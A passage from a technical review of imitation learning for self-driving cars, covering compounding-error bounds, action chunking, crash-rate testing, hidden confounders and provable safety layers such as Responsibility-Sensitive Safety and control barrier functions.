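C₂ is a constant, L again limits how steep the imitator's response is, and M limits how sharply that response bends. The growth is fast until it reaches a ceiling. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000, so if εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, cancelling the growth would take about 17,000 times as many recordings.

A simple imitator responds smoothly and uses only the current state, and any noise it adds is of the same kind in every state. Many ordinary steering networks fit that description. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and that the dynamics are smooth, deterministic and unknown to the learner. It covers any training method that involves no further driving, including behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning from fixed data, and offline adversarial imitation, even if the learner knows the cost function. It doesn't cover GAIL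 as normally used, because GAIL's policy drives during training.

The result is worse for systems that are stable only with the demonstrator in control. For any learner restricted to recordings, whatever form its policy takes, the gap can grow like 2ᵀεₙ up to a constant. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 61 for a drive of 1,000 steps. A traffic scene has that many once it includes a few dozen vehicles, but a car's own motion does not.

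Road vehicles most clearly violate the theorem's assumption that the learner does not know the dynamics. Engineers know which way a car moves when the wheels turn, and a learner with that knowledge can restrict itself to policies that keep the car stable. Plain behaviour cloning does not use this knowledge, so a good vehicle model offers no protection unless it is used in training. Some uncertainty also remains about icy surfaces, heavy loads and the reactions of other drivers. Human demonstrators are less smooth than the theorem's, but a learner that must work for every kind of driver must also work for smooth ones.

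### Ways past the lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues show that each restriction on simple imitators matters. In their example, a single deviation p becomes either ρp or −ρp at each step, plus the imitator's correction, where ρ is now a number above 1 and the sign is unknown. An imitator with a memory can observe one step, work out the sign and cancel the deviation. An imitator with a clock but no memory can alternate between the two possible corrections, one of which must cancel the deviation.

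A third imitator chooses between the two corrections by tossing a coin. Half the time it removes the deviation completely, and otherwise it multiplies it by 2ρ. With ρ = 1.05 and an initial deviation of 2 centimetres, the car has a 1 in 128 chance of being 3.6 metres off its path after seven tosses. Choosing by coin toss limits the average damage over a long drive, but few passengers would accept the risk of such a large deviation.

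Memory is the practical option for cars, since a driving network can take several past frames as input. But these examples defeat only one construction and do not guarantee that a network with memory will be stable on the road.

Rounding the actions into bins makes possible the exact agreement on which the bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues depend. But the rounding error then takes the place of η in the recursion, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that it can compound exponentially too. They also prove that exact agreement is hopeless without rounding. Even for a smooth function of one variable, n noise-free samples give an average error of about 1/n, but the learner's answer still differs from the true one with probability 1.

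With λ = 0.9, rounding that shifts the car by at most 2 centimetres per step never adds up to more than 20 centimetres, so the same bins work for a drive of any length. With λ = 1.05, the bins must be about 11 times finer for every additional 50 steps. Rounding is therefore harmless if the imitator already steers stably, but it does not make unstable steering stable. If the demonstrator's own controls move in the same discrete steps, there is no rounding error, and the theorems about exact agreement apply again under their other conditions. A driving program could meet this requirement, but a person turning a wheel does not.

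### Reacting less often, or later

Many robot controllers use action chunking, predicting several actions from one observation and carrying them out before taking another. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that with sufficiently long chunks, the imitator's squared deviation over a whole drive is at most its squared error on the demonstrator's states times a constant that does not depend on T.

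The proof requires open-loop stability because the imitator does not react to its own deviation during a chunk, so only the system's physics can shrink it. Suppose the deviation shrinks by a tenth per step and the imitator's reaction, once per chunk, multiplies it by at most 5. For a chunk of l steps, the deviation is guaranteed to shrink from one chunk to the next if 5 × 0.9ˡ is below 1, which requires at least 16 steps. The imitator must carry out the whole chunk. If it predicts 16 actions but replans after the first, it reacts at every step and the guarantee no longer holds. The imitator must also be stable under some model of the system, though the model may be wrong.

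A car controlled through its accelerations is not open-loop stable. An unwanted sideways speed of 0.1 metres per second persists when the sideways acceleration is zero, and moves the car 2 metres in 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that in robot arms, a fast low-level controller that tracks target positions can provide this stability. Such a controller could also stabilise a car if its targets were fixed to the lane, but not if they were measured from the car's current position, because they would then move sideways with the car.

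Even then, a long chunk is dangerous in traffic. In the earlier example, the car with good tyres stops in time if it reacts within one step. If the van brakes just as a 16-step chunk begins, the car covers 48 metres before responding and another 75 while braking. It has only 101 metres, so it hits the van. Any chunk longer than eight steps would also cause a collision.

Reacting late may work as well as reacting rarely. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compare chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps ago. They assume deterministic dynamics that do not themselves magnify differences in state or action, and policies that respond no more than one-for-one to a change of state. An ordinary imitator can still double its deviation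 at each step, because the old deviation persists and the reaction adds another of the same size. The cost gap can therefore grow like 2ᵀε. Over a chunk of k steps, the deviation persists and the k actions add at most k more of the same size, which gives

(k+1)ᵀᐟᵏ × ε.

A policy delayed by k steps has the same upper bound. Its observation comes from earlier in the drive, when less error had built up. Here, ε bounds the error of all the predicted actions, including those furthest ahead, so predicting further ahead helps only if the predictions stay accurate.

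In tests on a set of 90 robot-arm tasks, the best delayed policies succeeded 94% of the time, chunked policies 89% and single-step policies 69%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the delayed policy succeeded 52% of the time and the chunked policy 75%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of different ages.

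The theory guarantees little for a car in traffic. A car whose tires grip the road roughly satisfies the assumption about its dynamics, and human drivers do react to what they saw a moment ago. But over 200 steps, a delay of ten steps still allows the error to grow by a factor of 11²⁰, about 7 × 10²⁰. Reducing that factor to about 10,000 would take a delay of 100 steps, and the car would then be steering by what the road looked like ten seconds earlier. Even a ten-step delay is too long for the car to stop behind the van. If the actions are target positions that the car reaches almost at once, the error grows much more slowly, by about T² over T steps without a delay and T²/k with a delay of k steps. This case is closer to lane-keeping with a good tracking controller, as long as no other vehicle does anything unexpected.

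### Recording the recoveries

Better recordings can help even if the system is unstable without a driver. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions in some of the drives. The car carries out the disturbed action, but the recording keeps the intended one, so the imitator learns the correction without learning the noise. They prove that this keeps errors from compounding exponentially if the demonstrator's closed loop is stable and the dynamics and policies are smooth. One round of recording is enough, and the demonstrator doesn't have to label states reached by a partly trained imitator.

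The disturbances need not reach every possible state, because they enter through the same controls as the imitator's errors and so push the car in the directions those errors would. Some drives must remain undisturbed, because noise can shift the average path in a nonlinear system, and an imitator trained only on noisy drives may reproduce that shift however many there are.

Simchowitz and colleagues have a related result for recordings that are already varied. The cost gap of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only linearly with T if the demonstrator's states at each step after the first are spread smoothly over a region, with little probability near its edge. The demonstrator's loop must again be stable, both policies must be deterministic and smooth, and the imitation error must already be small.

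Lane-keeping plausibly comes close to these conditions. Drivers drift within the lane and recover, and gusts of wind disturb the car much as deliberate noise would, so the recordings include the driver's corrections. A test car with electronic steering could add more disturbances on a closed track. Merging fits the conditions less well, because two almost identical drives can end with the car ahead of a van in one and behind it in the other. Small differences then grow instead of fading, even with a competent driver.

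Disturbances small enough to be acceptable on a public road produce only states close to normal driving. An imitator can learn from them how to correct a drift of 20 centimetres, but not what to do when the van is already braking and the gap is too short.

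## From a bound on cost to a bound on crashes

The bounds on the cost gap hold for any cost function, so an engineer can choose one that counts only crashes. Suppose the cost is 1 at the step where the car hits something or leaves the road, and 0 at every other step, including those after the crash. The total cost of a drive is then either 0 or 1, so its expected cost is the probability of a crash.

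With ε as the total variation distance between the two drivers' occupancy distributions, the occupancy bound allows the imitator at most εT more expected crash steps than the demonstrator. A drive with a crash contains at least one crash step, so the probability of a crash cannot exceed the expected number of crash steps. Therefore

P(imitator crashes) ≤ demonstrator's expected number of crash steps + εT.

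If every step from a crash to the end of the drive counts as a crash state, the formula still holds, but the first term overstates the demonstrator's risk because it counts the same crash many times.

Two other bounds also improve, because a drive can incur the crash cost only once. For a deterministic demonstrator, the chance that a behaviour-cloned imitator makes any mistake in T steps is at most Tε, where ε is now its error rate on the demonstrator's states. A mistake can add at most one crash, so the quadratic bound T²ε becomes Tε. In DAgger's bound, u is at most 1, which again gives Tε at worst. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues for stable imitators cannot use the crash cost, because it requires a cost that changes gradually with the state, and the crash cost jumps from 0 to 1 between a near miss and a touch.

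A bound on the cost gap can therefore be a bound on crashes. Its usefulness depends on how small ε can be and how we could verify that.

### Three million hours

The figures here are illustrative, not published results. At 10 steps a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. If imitation may add no more than one crash in a million hours, εT must be at most 10⁻⁶, so ε must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹, or one step in 36 billion.

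The 3/n rule, or rule of three, gives the amount of testing needed to confirm such a rate. It works because the chance of never seeing an event of probability p in n independent trials is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

Suppose an observer watches the imitator drive and flags any step at which the car is somewhere the demonstrator would not have taken it. To show that such steps make up less than 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, the observer must watch about 108 billion steps, or 3 million hours, without flagging any. Counting crashes directly, without measuring imitation error, also takes 3 million crash-free hours to show a rate below one per million hours. The tolerated error per step is T times smaller than the tolerated risk per hour, but each hour contains T steps, so the horizon T cancels and the two figures agree. Counting crashes is more informative because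 it covers the whole crash rate, not only the part that imitation adds.

Both calculations assume independent trials. This makes the imitation test look better than it is, because successive steps of one drive are nearly identical. Hours driven on different days and roads are closer to independent. The observer in the imitation test would also have to recognise every state that the demonstrator avoids, and nobody has a list of those states. The same rule applies to mileage studies on public roads, but their observers only have to recognise crashes.

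If the demonstrator is deterministic, an engineer can run a safer test by counting drives in which the imitator ever disagrees with it, as Foster and colleagues do. The imitator only predicts during these drives, so it endangers nobody. The test still takes 3 million hour-long drives with no disagreements. Relying on their training theorem instead of a test would take far more driving. For the earlier controller with 1,000 parameters, the theorem guarantees at most one added crash in a million hours after about 89 billion hours of recordings.

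Bounding imitation error can therefore save testing only if there is other evidence for the bound, such as the physics of the car, besides a count of steps without an error.

### Errors confined to emergencies

Suppose one step in a million is part of an emergency. An imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly except in emergencies, when it always does the wrong thing. If we ignore what happens after a crash, its occupancy distribution differs from the demonstrator's by at most one in a million, which would be an extraordinary result for any training method. If each emergency lasts two seconds, one occurs every 556 hours on average, and the imitator crashes each time. At 30 metres per second, it travels about 60,000 kilometres between crashes.

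This is consistent with the theorem, which for ε = 10⁻⁶ allows an added crash probability of 3.6% per hour, 20 times the imitator's actual rate.

Ordinary training could easily produce an imitator close to this one. Ten thousand hours of recordings would contain about 18 emergencies. The time steps in those emergencies make up about a millionth of the terms in the training loss, so unless engineers give them extra weight, a slight improvement in everyday lane-keeping can outweigh errors on all of them. A GAIL classifier has a similar problem, since it gains almost no accuracy by learning to recognise emergencies.

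Testing emergencies separately requires far less driving. If one occurs every 556 hours, a limit of one crash in a million hours allows the imitator to fail in about one emergency in 1,800. By the rule of three, about 5,400 independent staged emergencies without a failure would show that it meets this limit, in place of 3 million hours on the road. This approach requires knowing how often emergencies occur, staging them in the same proportions as in real traffic, and having other evidence that the imitator does not crash in ordinary driving. It also requires anticipating every type of emergency.

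### What the demonstrator wants, and how well she drives

Counting crashes avoids the question of what the demonstrator's cost c* contains only if the underlying bound holds for every cost. A guarantee about c* alone is much weaker. Suppose c* assigns a cost of 1 to each second of delay and 600 to a crash. An imitator that arrives six seconds earlier than the demonstrator but crashes in one more drive out of every hundred has a cost gap of zero. A passenger who considers a crash ten thousand times worse than its cost under c* would not accept that trade. c* could also assign the same cost to hitting a traffic cone and hitting a cyclist.

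More recordings do not necessarily reveal c*. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that if the recordings leave out the outcome used to judge performance, even unlimited data cannot determine how well every candidate policy would do. A driver who leaves a long gap may be afraid of crashing, or she may just dislike braking hard. Her recordings could look the same either way, although the two motives would lead to different choices in an emergency.

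The first term of the crash formula, the demonstrator's own crashes, remains even if the copy is perfect. In their analysis of safety layers, Geiger and Straehle assume a demonstrator that always acts safely. Real drivers often do not, and this may not show in recordings without crashes. With the speeds and braking limits of the earlier example, the car needs a gap of about 22 metres to avoid a collision if the van brakes as hard as it can. A driver who follows at 15 metres may finish every recorded drive without a crash because no van ahead of her ever braked that hard. The imitator then learns to follow at 15 metres too.

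The rule of three also applies to evidence about the demonstrator. Ten thousand recorded hours without a crash show only that her rate is below about three crashes per 10,000 hours, which is 300 times the target of one per million. Accident statistics cover many more hours, but they describe the whole population of drivers, so a company would have to show that the people it recorded are at least as safe.

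### Rare disasters inside an average

An average can also be low even when a few drives go very badly. The two imitators in the earlier example are both too close to the van for an average of 10 steps per drive, but in the worst 5% of drives, one is too close for 10 steps and the other for all 200.

The average cost over the worst share α of drives is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove that matching occupancy distributions does not control CVaR. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. If that distance is ε, the two drivers' CVaR can still differ by ε/α or more, because a small difference in average cost may fall entirely within the worst share α of drives, where it is 1/α times as large. This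 factor is 20 for the worst 5% of drives, as in the example, and a million for the worst drive in a million.

Two methods include tail cost in the training objective. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found that policies trained with GAIL had a higher average cost in their worst 10% of runs than the demonstrator did on four of five simulated control tasks. Their method adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective, and it lowered this cost on all five. On Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, the cost was 6.3 for the demonstrator, 13.3 for GAIL and 9.4 for the new method. Each figure is the average of the worst five of 50 runs.

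Lacotte and colleagues dispute part of this result. They used the same GAIL code and did not find such poor tails, which did not surprise them because only the policy is random in those tasks. They also object that RAIL compares the imitator's bad runs with the demonstrator's average behaviour, and so does not account for how risky the demonstrator is. Their own method matches the imitator's bad runs with the demonstrator's bad runs. After they added noise to the tasks, its average over the worst 30% of runs was better than GAIL's on all four tasks they tried, though on one of them, swinging up a pendulum, every method still did much worse than the demonstrator.

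The worst 30% or even 10% of runs is a much broader category than one-in-a-million crashes. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations, far more than the original GAIL experiments. They explain that tail methods need more because only runs in the tail provide information about it. At α = 10⁻⁶, collecting 100 tail runs would take about 100 million drives.

If the cost counts only crashes, CVaR adds no information beyond the average cost. When the crash probability p is smaller than α, the worst share α of drives contains every crash, so the CVaR is p/α, the average cost divided by the known α. Tail methods are useful when a cost mixes crashes with everyday discomfort and nobody knows how to separate the two. Geiger and Straehle criticise tail methods on similar grounds, because these methods limit the risk of a high imitation cost and have no separate safety constraint.

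### What the demonstrator could see

Highway datasets filmed by drones contain the position and speed of every car but not the tail lights, which the drivers could see. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim reduce the problem to a toy model with two actions. The correct action depends on the recorded traffic and on the tail light of the car in front, which is on half the time, whatever the recorded traffic looks like. The demonstrator sees the light and always acts correctly, but in the recordings she appears to choose between the two actions at random, with equal probability. An imitator that reproduces these frequencies perfectly is right only half the time.

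The imitation error measured on the recorded variables is exactly zero. The crash formula is still correct, but its ε refers to the full state, which includes the unrecorded tail light. Testing the imitator on more drone recordings would not expose the problem, but letting it drive would, because in a longer drive its wrong actions would eventually affect the cars' positions.

Missing information is sometimes harmless. Copying the recorded frequencies would work, for example, if the tail light influenced the driver's choice but had no bearing on how well that choice turned out. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give an exact condition, based on a diagram of which variables influence which. Some set of the imitator's inputs must account for every connection between the action and the performance, other than the effect of the action itself. Copying the demonstrator's action frequencies given those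 inputs then matches her performance. Without such a set, no method can guarantee a match from the diagram and the recordings in general, although the particular numbers in the data sometimes make one possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to a series of decisions. Its examples include a car horn that a camera cannot record and a side view that a car without side cameras lacks.

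An imitator can also go wrong by relying on something it does see. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a standard example in which the imitator learns to brake when the brake indicator light is already on. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a tenth of a second later. If the demonstrator brakes for three seconds once a minute, an imitator that repeats her last action is wrong in only 2 of every 600 steps, when the braking starts and when it stops. It agrees with her 99.7% of the time, but when it drives by itself, it never begins to brake.

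Hidden information can be a problem even when the demonstrator is a program. In CARLA, a driving simulator, researchers often train a camera-based imitator to copy a program with access to the simulator's exact data. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) observe in *LEAD* that such a program brakes for pedestrians the imitator cannot see, and passes close to other cars because it has their exact speeds. They call these close passes "successful but dangerous demonstrations". They changed the program to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the imitator's view, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room when turning across oncoming traffic.

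The program's own driving score stayed about the same, but imitators trained on the same amount of data from it did better. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, up to a maximum of 100. Averaged over three training runs, the imitators' score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 kilometres, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. Part of the gain may come from completing more of the route, so these figures do not measure crashes alone. But the experiment shows that demonstrators with similar scores can produce imitators of quite different quality, which no bound on the demonstrator's own performance would predict.

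Memory may recover some of the missing information, since earlier frames can show that the car in front is slowing down. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, develops an imitation method that uses the history of a run in this way and proves how fast it converges. The experiments involve airline ticket pricing and simulated robots, not cars. In driving, memory can also mislead the imitator, just as the brake light does, because it gives the imitator access to its own previous actions.

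### Keeping a larger clearance

Imitation can be proved safe if the error is small at every step, not just on average. Suppose the imitator is never more than 0.2 metres from where the demonstrator would be at the same moment, and the demonstrator always keeps at least 0.5 metres between the car's body and anything it could hit. Moving the car by 0.2 metres can reduce a distance by at most 0.2 metres, so the imitator always has at least 0.3 metres left and never crashes, however long it drives. The argument doesn't depend on T or on how often emergencies occur.

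The error recursion in the previous section gave a limit of 0.2 metres for an imitator that steers stably. In the unstable case, where the deviation grows by 5% per step, it passes 0.5 metres after 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds.

The clearance argument compares the imitator's drive with one by the demonstrator in which everyone else behaves the same way. If a neighbouring driver moves over because the imitator has drifted, the clearance must cover her movement as well. At 30 metres per second, a timing difference of 7 milliseconds shifts a car 0.2 metres along the road, so the deviation along the road will normally be larger than the deviation across it, and the clearance along the road must be larger too. The argument suits lane-keeping better than merging. If the imitator merges behind a van when the demonstrator would have merged ahead of it, the deviation is many metres, and the argument can't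 show that the manoeuvre was safe even if it was.

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) certifies a limit on the deviation using two layers of control. The upper layer is an imitator trained to match both the demonstrator's actions and how those actions change with the state, so that it learns how the demonstrator would respond to a small displacement. Its training loss uses the worst step of each recorded run instead of the average step. The lower layer is an adaptive controller that predicts the system's motion, compares the prediction with the actual motion, and adds a correction for the difference. This compensates for gusts of wind or an inaccurate model without any training.

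Their analysis starts from a demonstrator whose control is contracting, which means that any two runs under it approach each other at no less than some known rate λ. If there are no disturbances and both drivers start from the same state, the imitator's deviation never exceeds

(Δ/λ) × the largest action error on the imitator's own path,

where Δ limits how strongly an action moves the system. For example, if the action is a sideways speed (so Δ = 1) and deviations shrink at a rate of 0.5 per second, an imitator whose action is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres per second stays within 0.2 metres.

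This limit holds at every moment, as the clearance argument requires. But nobody knows the largest action error in advance, and real systems have disturbances, so the final certificate is weaker. It adds a limit for the imitator to one for the adaptive controller, and the sum bounds the deviation averaged over many runs, at the moment when that average is largest. If that average is 0.2 metres, the deviation could still reach 0.5 metres in up to 40% of runs. To guarantee from the average alone that this happens in fewer than one run in a million, the average would have to be below half a micrometre.

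Gahlawat and colleagues also prove a limit for the lower layer that holds at any given moment with a chosen probability. This limit grows slowly as the permitted failure probability shrinks. If it follows their growth rate exactly, it becomes about 28 times as large when that probability falls from 1% to 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹, the level needed at each step for one failure in a million hours. The imitator's limit grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability, so the same change would make it about 360 million times as large. Because the imitator's limit shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/n as the number of recordings n increases, the engineers would need at least 360 million times as many recordings to compensate. The layers can thus make disturbances manageable at very low failure rates, but they don't make the imitation error any easier to certify.

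The certificate also assumes that engineers know the contraction rate and limits on the model's errors, and it compares the system with the recorded training runs. Gahlawat and colleagues tested the design on a synthetic system with four state variables, using 20 training runs, but have not tested it on a car. When they added disturbances, the imitator alone became unstable, while the two layers together kept the deviation bounded across 100 runs.

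A proof of safety by clearance also requires a demonstrator that reliably keeps its distance. For a human driver, 10,000 hours of recordings cannot establish this, because it is also a claim about rare events. If the demonstrator is a program, it can come with a proof that it keeps at least 0.5 metres from everything, under stated limits on other road users' behaviour. An imitator that provably stays within 0.2 metres of the program's position is then safe under the same limits.

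## Worst-case proofs for a safety layer

Engineers can prove that a safety layer prevents collisions without knowing anything about the imitation error. The layer can replace any action, so the proof holds whatever the network outputs, even if every action it outputs would accelerate the car into a van. The proof does require an exact test of whether an action is safe, and an argument that the car will always have an action that passes.

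### What makes an action safe

Geiger and Straehle start from a safety cost d(s), which describes a single moment and is separate from the demonstrator's cost c*. In their experiments, d is minus the distance between the car and the nearest vehicle or road edge. A positive value means a collision.

A car one metre behind a stationary lorry has a d of −1 even at 30 metres per second, so the test has to look ahead. The worst future safety cost of taking action a in state s is

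w(s, a) = min over π of [max over σ and t′ of d(sₜ′)],

where π is the way the car continues after a, σ is the behaviour of everyone else on the road, and t′ runs over the later steps up to T. For each continuation, the formula finds the worst moment under the worst behaviour that the stated limits allow. It then picks the continuation whose worst moment is least bad. The safe action set contains every action for which w(s, a) ≤ 0.

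Suppose the car is 22 metres behind the van, both travel at 30 metres per second, and the braking limits are again 6 metres per second squared for the car and 8 for the van. In the worst case, the van brakes fully at once and stops after 56.25 metres. If the car holds its speed for one step and then brakes, it needs 78 metres to stop and ends up 25 centimetres behind the van, so w = −0.25. If it instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for that step, it needs about 79 metres, and w is about 0.76. The safe action set therefore includes holding speed but excludes this gentle acceleration, even though the worst-case collision would come more than four seconds later.

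Geiger and Straehle check only an emergency stop and a few evasive manoeuvres instead of searching every possible continuation. Leaving out the others can only make w larger, so the layer may reject a safe action but cannot accept an unsafe one. For the other vehicles, they use reachability analysis. They use each vehicle's maximum speed and acceleration to calculate a rectangle containing every position it could reach by each future step, then check the car's manoeuvre against these rectangles. The rectangles grow quickly. If a neighbouring car could keep accelerating sideways at 1 metre per second squared, its rectangle would extend 12.5 metres (more than three motorway lanes) to each side after five seconds.

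### From sample actions to a whole set

This test checks one action at a time, but the network can output infinitely many. Geiger and Straehle divide the range of accelerations, along and across the road, into about 100 boxes and look for boxes in which every action is safe. They have two ways to show that a whole box is safe with a finite number of checks.

One uses Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Suppose that d changes by at most α times any change in the state, and that one step of driving magnifies a difference between two states, or between two actions, by at most a factor of β. A small change in the first action can then grow by a factor of β at each step, and d multiplies the result by α. Taking maxima and minima does not increase the rate of change. So w changes by at most α × max(1, βᵀ) times the change in a, and if w is negative for one action,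 every action within a distance of

|w| / (α × max(1, βᵀ))

is safe too.

This radius is very sensitive to β because the horizon T is in the exponent. With α = 2, the value in Geiger and Straehle's experiments, and T = 40, an action with w = −1 certifies its neighbours within about 0.07 metres per second squared if β = 1.05, but only within 0.0003 if β = 1.2. If accelerations range from −8 to 8 and the grid has ten boxes in each direction, the centre of a box is 0.8 from its edges. Certifying the whole box from its centre then requires a worst-case clearance of 11 metres if β = 1.05 and 2.4 kilometres if β = 1.2.

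A calculation for a specific manoeuvre can be much less pessimistic than the general formula. In the van example, w changes by about half a metre for each metre per second squared of acceleration, because the action lasts a tenth of a second. A clearance of one metre therefore certifies accelerations up to about 2 metres per second squared higher. The same motion has a β of 1.1 if we measure the difference between two states by its largest component, in metres or metres per second. With that β, the general formula certifies a radius of only 0.004 over the 50 steps the car needs to stop, which is nearly 500 times smaller.

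The alternative is to check the corners of each box. If w is a convex function of the action, its largest value over a box is at a corner, so a box is safe if its four corners are, and β doesn't have to be estimated. This requires linear dynamics, continuations fixed in advance and a convex d. Distance from an obstacle is not convex in the required way. Swerving left and swerving right of a stopped lorry can both be safe, while the action halfway between them hits it. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that their driving experiments satisfy the conditions only roughly and conjecture that the proof can be extended, but their strict guarantee is for the Lipschitz version.

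Once the layer has found the safe boxes, it leaves any proposed action inside one of them unchanged and moves every other action to the corresponding point of the nearest safe box. The probability density of a final action is the density that the network gave to that action, plus the density it gave to each unsafe action that the layer would move there, with a scaling factor if the boxes differ in size. GAIL needs these densities to update the policy, and because they are easy to compute, engineers can train the network with the layer in place. However, two nearly identical proposals on either side of a boundary can end up in different boxes, which may complicate training.

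The method is also slow. Computing one safe set took about 1.5 seconds on a standard processor, 15 times too long for a controller that acts ten times a second. Geiger and Straehle expect parallel code to shorten this substantially.

### A plan in reserve

The layer may find no safe box even when safe actions exist, because a box counts as safe only if every action in it is safe. The layer then uses the stored fallback manoeuvre.

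Suppose that at step 1 the car has a safe action, followed by an emergency stop that avoids collision whatever the others do. The car takes the action, and at step 2 the layer searches for a new safe box with a new fallback. If it finds one, the car takes an action from that box, and the new fallback replaces the old one. If it finds none, the car carries out the first step of the stored emergency stop and keeps the rest in memory. The rest is still safe because the original check covered everything the others could do. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so by induction the car has no collision before T.

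The guarantee ends at T, but engineers can extend it by requiring every fallback to end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. *SanDRA* (2025), which adds a reachability check to a language model's driving decisions, calls this an "invariably safe state". Its motorway example is following the vehicle ahead under a provably correct cruise controller.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs assumptions about the car, its sensors and other people instead of a small ε. Geiger and Straehle can treat the motion model f as known because oₜ includes any uncertainty about it. Including tyre grip in that uncertainty makes the guarantee more robust and the safe action set smaller.

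The layer also needs the position of everything around the car. In the experiments it reads positions from drone recordings, which a car on the road does not have. Engineers can allow for a position error of half a metre by subtracting half a metre from every gap, but no margin accounts for a motorcycle that the sensors missed. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies similar fail-safe planning to situations where the car's sensors cannot cover the whole scene.

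The proof assumes that other road users stay within set limits on speed and acceleration, and that the car starts with at least one safe action. Geiger and Straehle removed initially unsafe states from their data for every method they compared. Ignoring vehicles behind the car also makes it much easier to meet the second condition. Geiger and Straehle note that if following drivers might ram the car deliberately, most initial states could already be unsafe.

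### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, justify such exclusions in terms of responsibility. When a car is surrounded by traffic in the middle lane of a motorway, no action can rule out a collision, because any neighbouring vehicle could steer into it. Forbidding the situation, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore offers a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause a collision and will compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

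RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalizes five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. Let v be the car's speed and v′ the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car takes a time r to respond, accelerates by at most a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most b′. The safe gap is

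v r + ½ a r² + (v + a r)²/(2b) − v′²/(2b′),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it responds, and the other two are the braking distances of the car and the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 30 metres per second, with r = 0.1, a = 3, b = 6 and b′ = 8, the safe gap is about 23 metres.

When the gap falls below this value, the car must brake at b or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It may not set off again while the gap is unsafe. The proof is again by induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and at that moment the car still has just enough room for this response, so each unsafe period ends without a collision. The proof holds for a drive of any length and requires no search over manoeuvres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the proof with a computer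 theorem prover for motion along the road, and derived Python code from the verified model in a way that preserves the proof.

When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and obeys the lowest. This works only if the rules are consistent. If they also required the car to speed up when another vehicle approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

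Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensor failures separately. They aim for no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensors, because at least two independent subsystems detect every object. The rule of three shows how this could work. A subsystem with no failures in 100,000 hours probably has a failure rate below three per 100,000 hours, and two independent subsystems with that rate would both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. But low sun or heavy rain could affect both at once, and 100,000 hours are far too few to show that joint failures are that rare.

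### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside a set of safe states and zero on its edge. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, explain the underlying theorem, which Nagumo published in 1942: a system can stay in a set if its velocity at every point on the edge points inwards or along the edge. A safety layer based on h starts to act before the car reaches the edge, by requiring that

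rate of change of h ≥ −k h,

where k is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. The layer makes the smallest change to the network's action that satisfies this condition. (Ahmed and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which conflicts with their own condition at the edge.)

Suppose the car should stay at least one second behind the van, and let h be the gap minus the distance the car covers in one second. At equal speeds of 30 metres per second and a gap of 32 metres, h = 2. With k = 0.5, the condition allows an acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared. If the network outputs 2, the layer reduces it to 1. But if the van is doing only 20 metres per second, the condition requires the car to brake at 9 metres per second squared, and its brakes can deliver only 6. This h is therefore not a valid barrier function,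 because a valid one leaves the car with an action that meets the condition in every safe state.

Including the braking distances solves the problem. Ignoring response time, let

h = gap − v²/(2b) + v′²/(2b′).

If both vehicles brake as hard as they can, the changes in the three terms cancel and h stays constant, so the car always has an action that satisfies the condition. The edge of this safe set is the RSS safe gap with r = 0. The methods are also closely related beyond this case. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares a type of barrier function with two other designs, and all three rely on a backup manoeuvre.

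| The proof needs | Geiger and Straehle | RSS | Control barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of the car | Known dynamics | Response time and limits on acceleration and braking | Known dynamics |
| Correct perception | Yes | Yes, with a separate argument about sensor failures | Yes |
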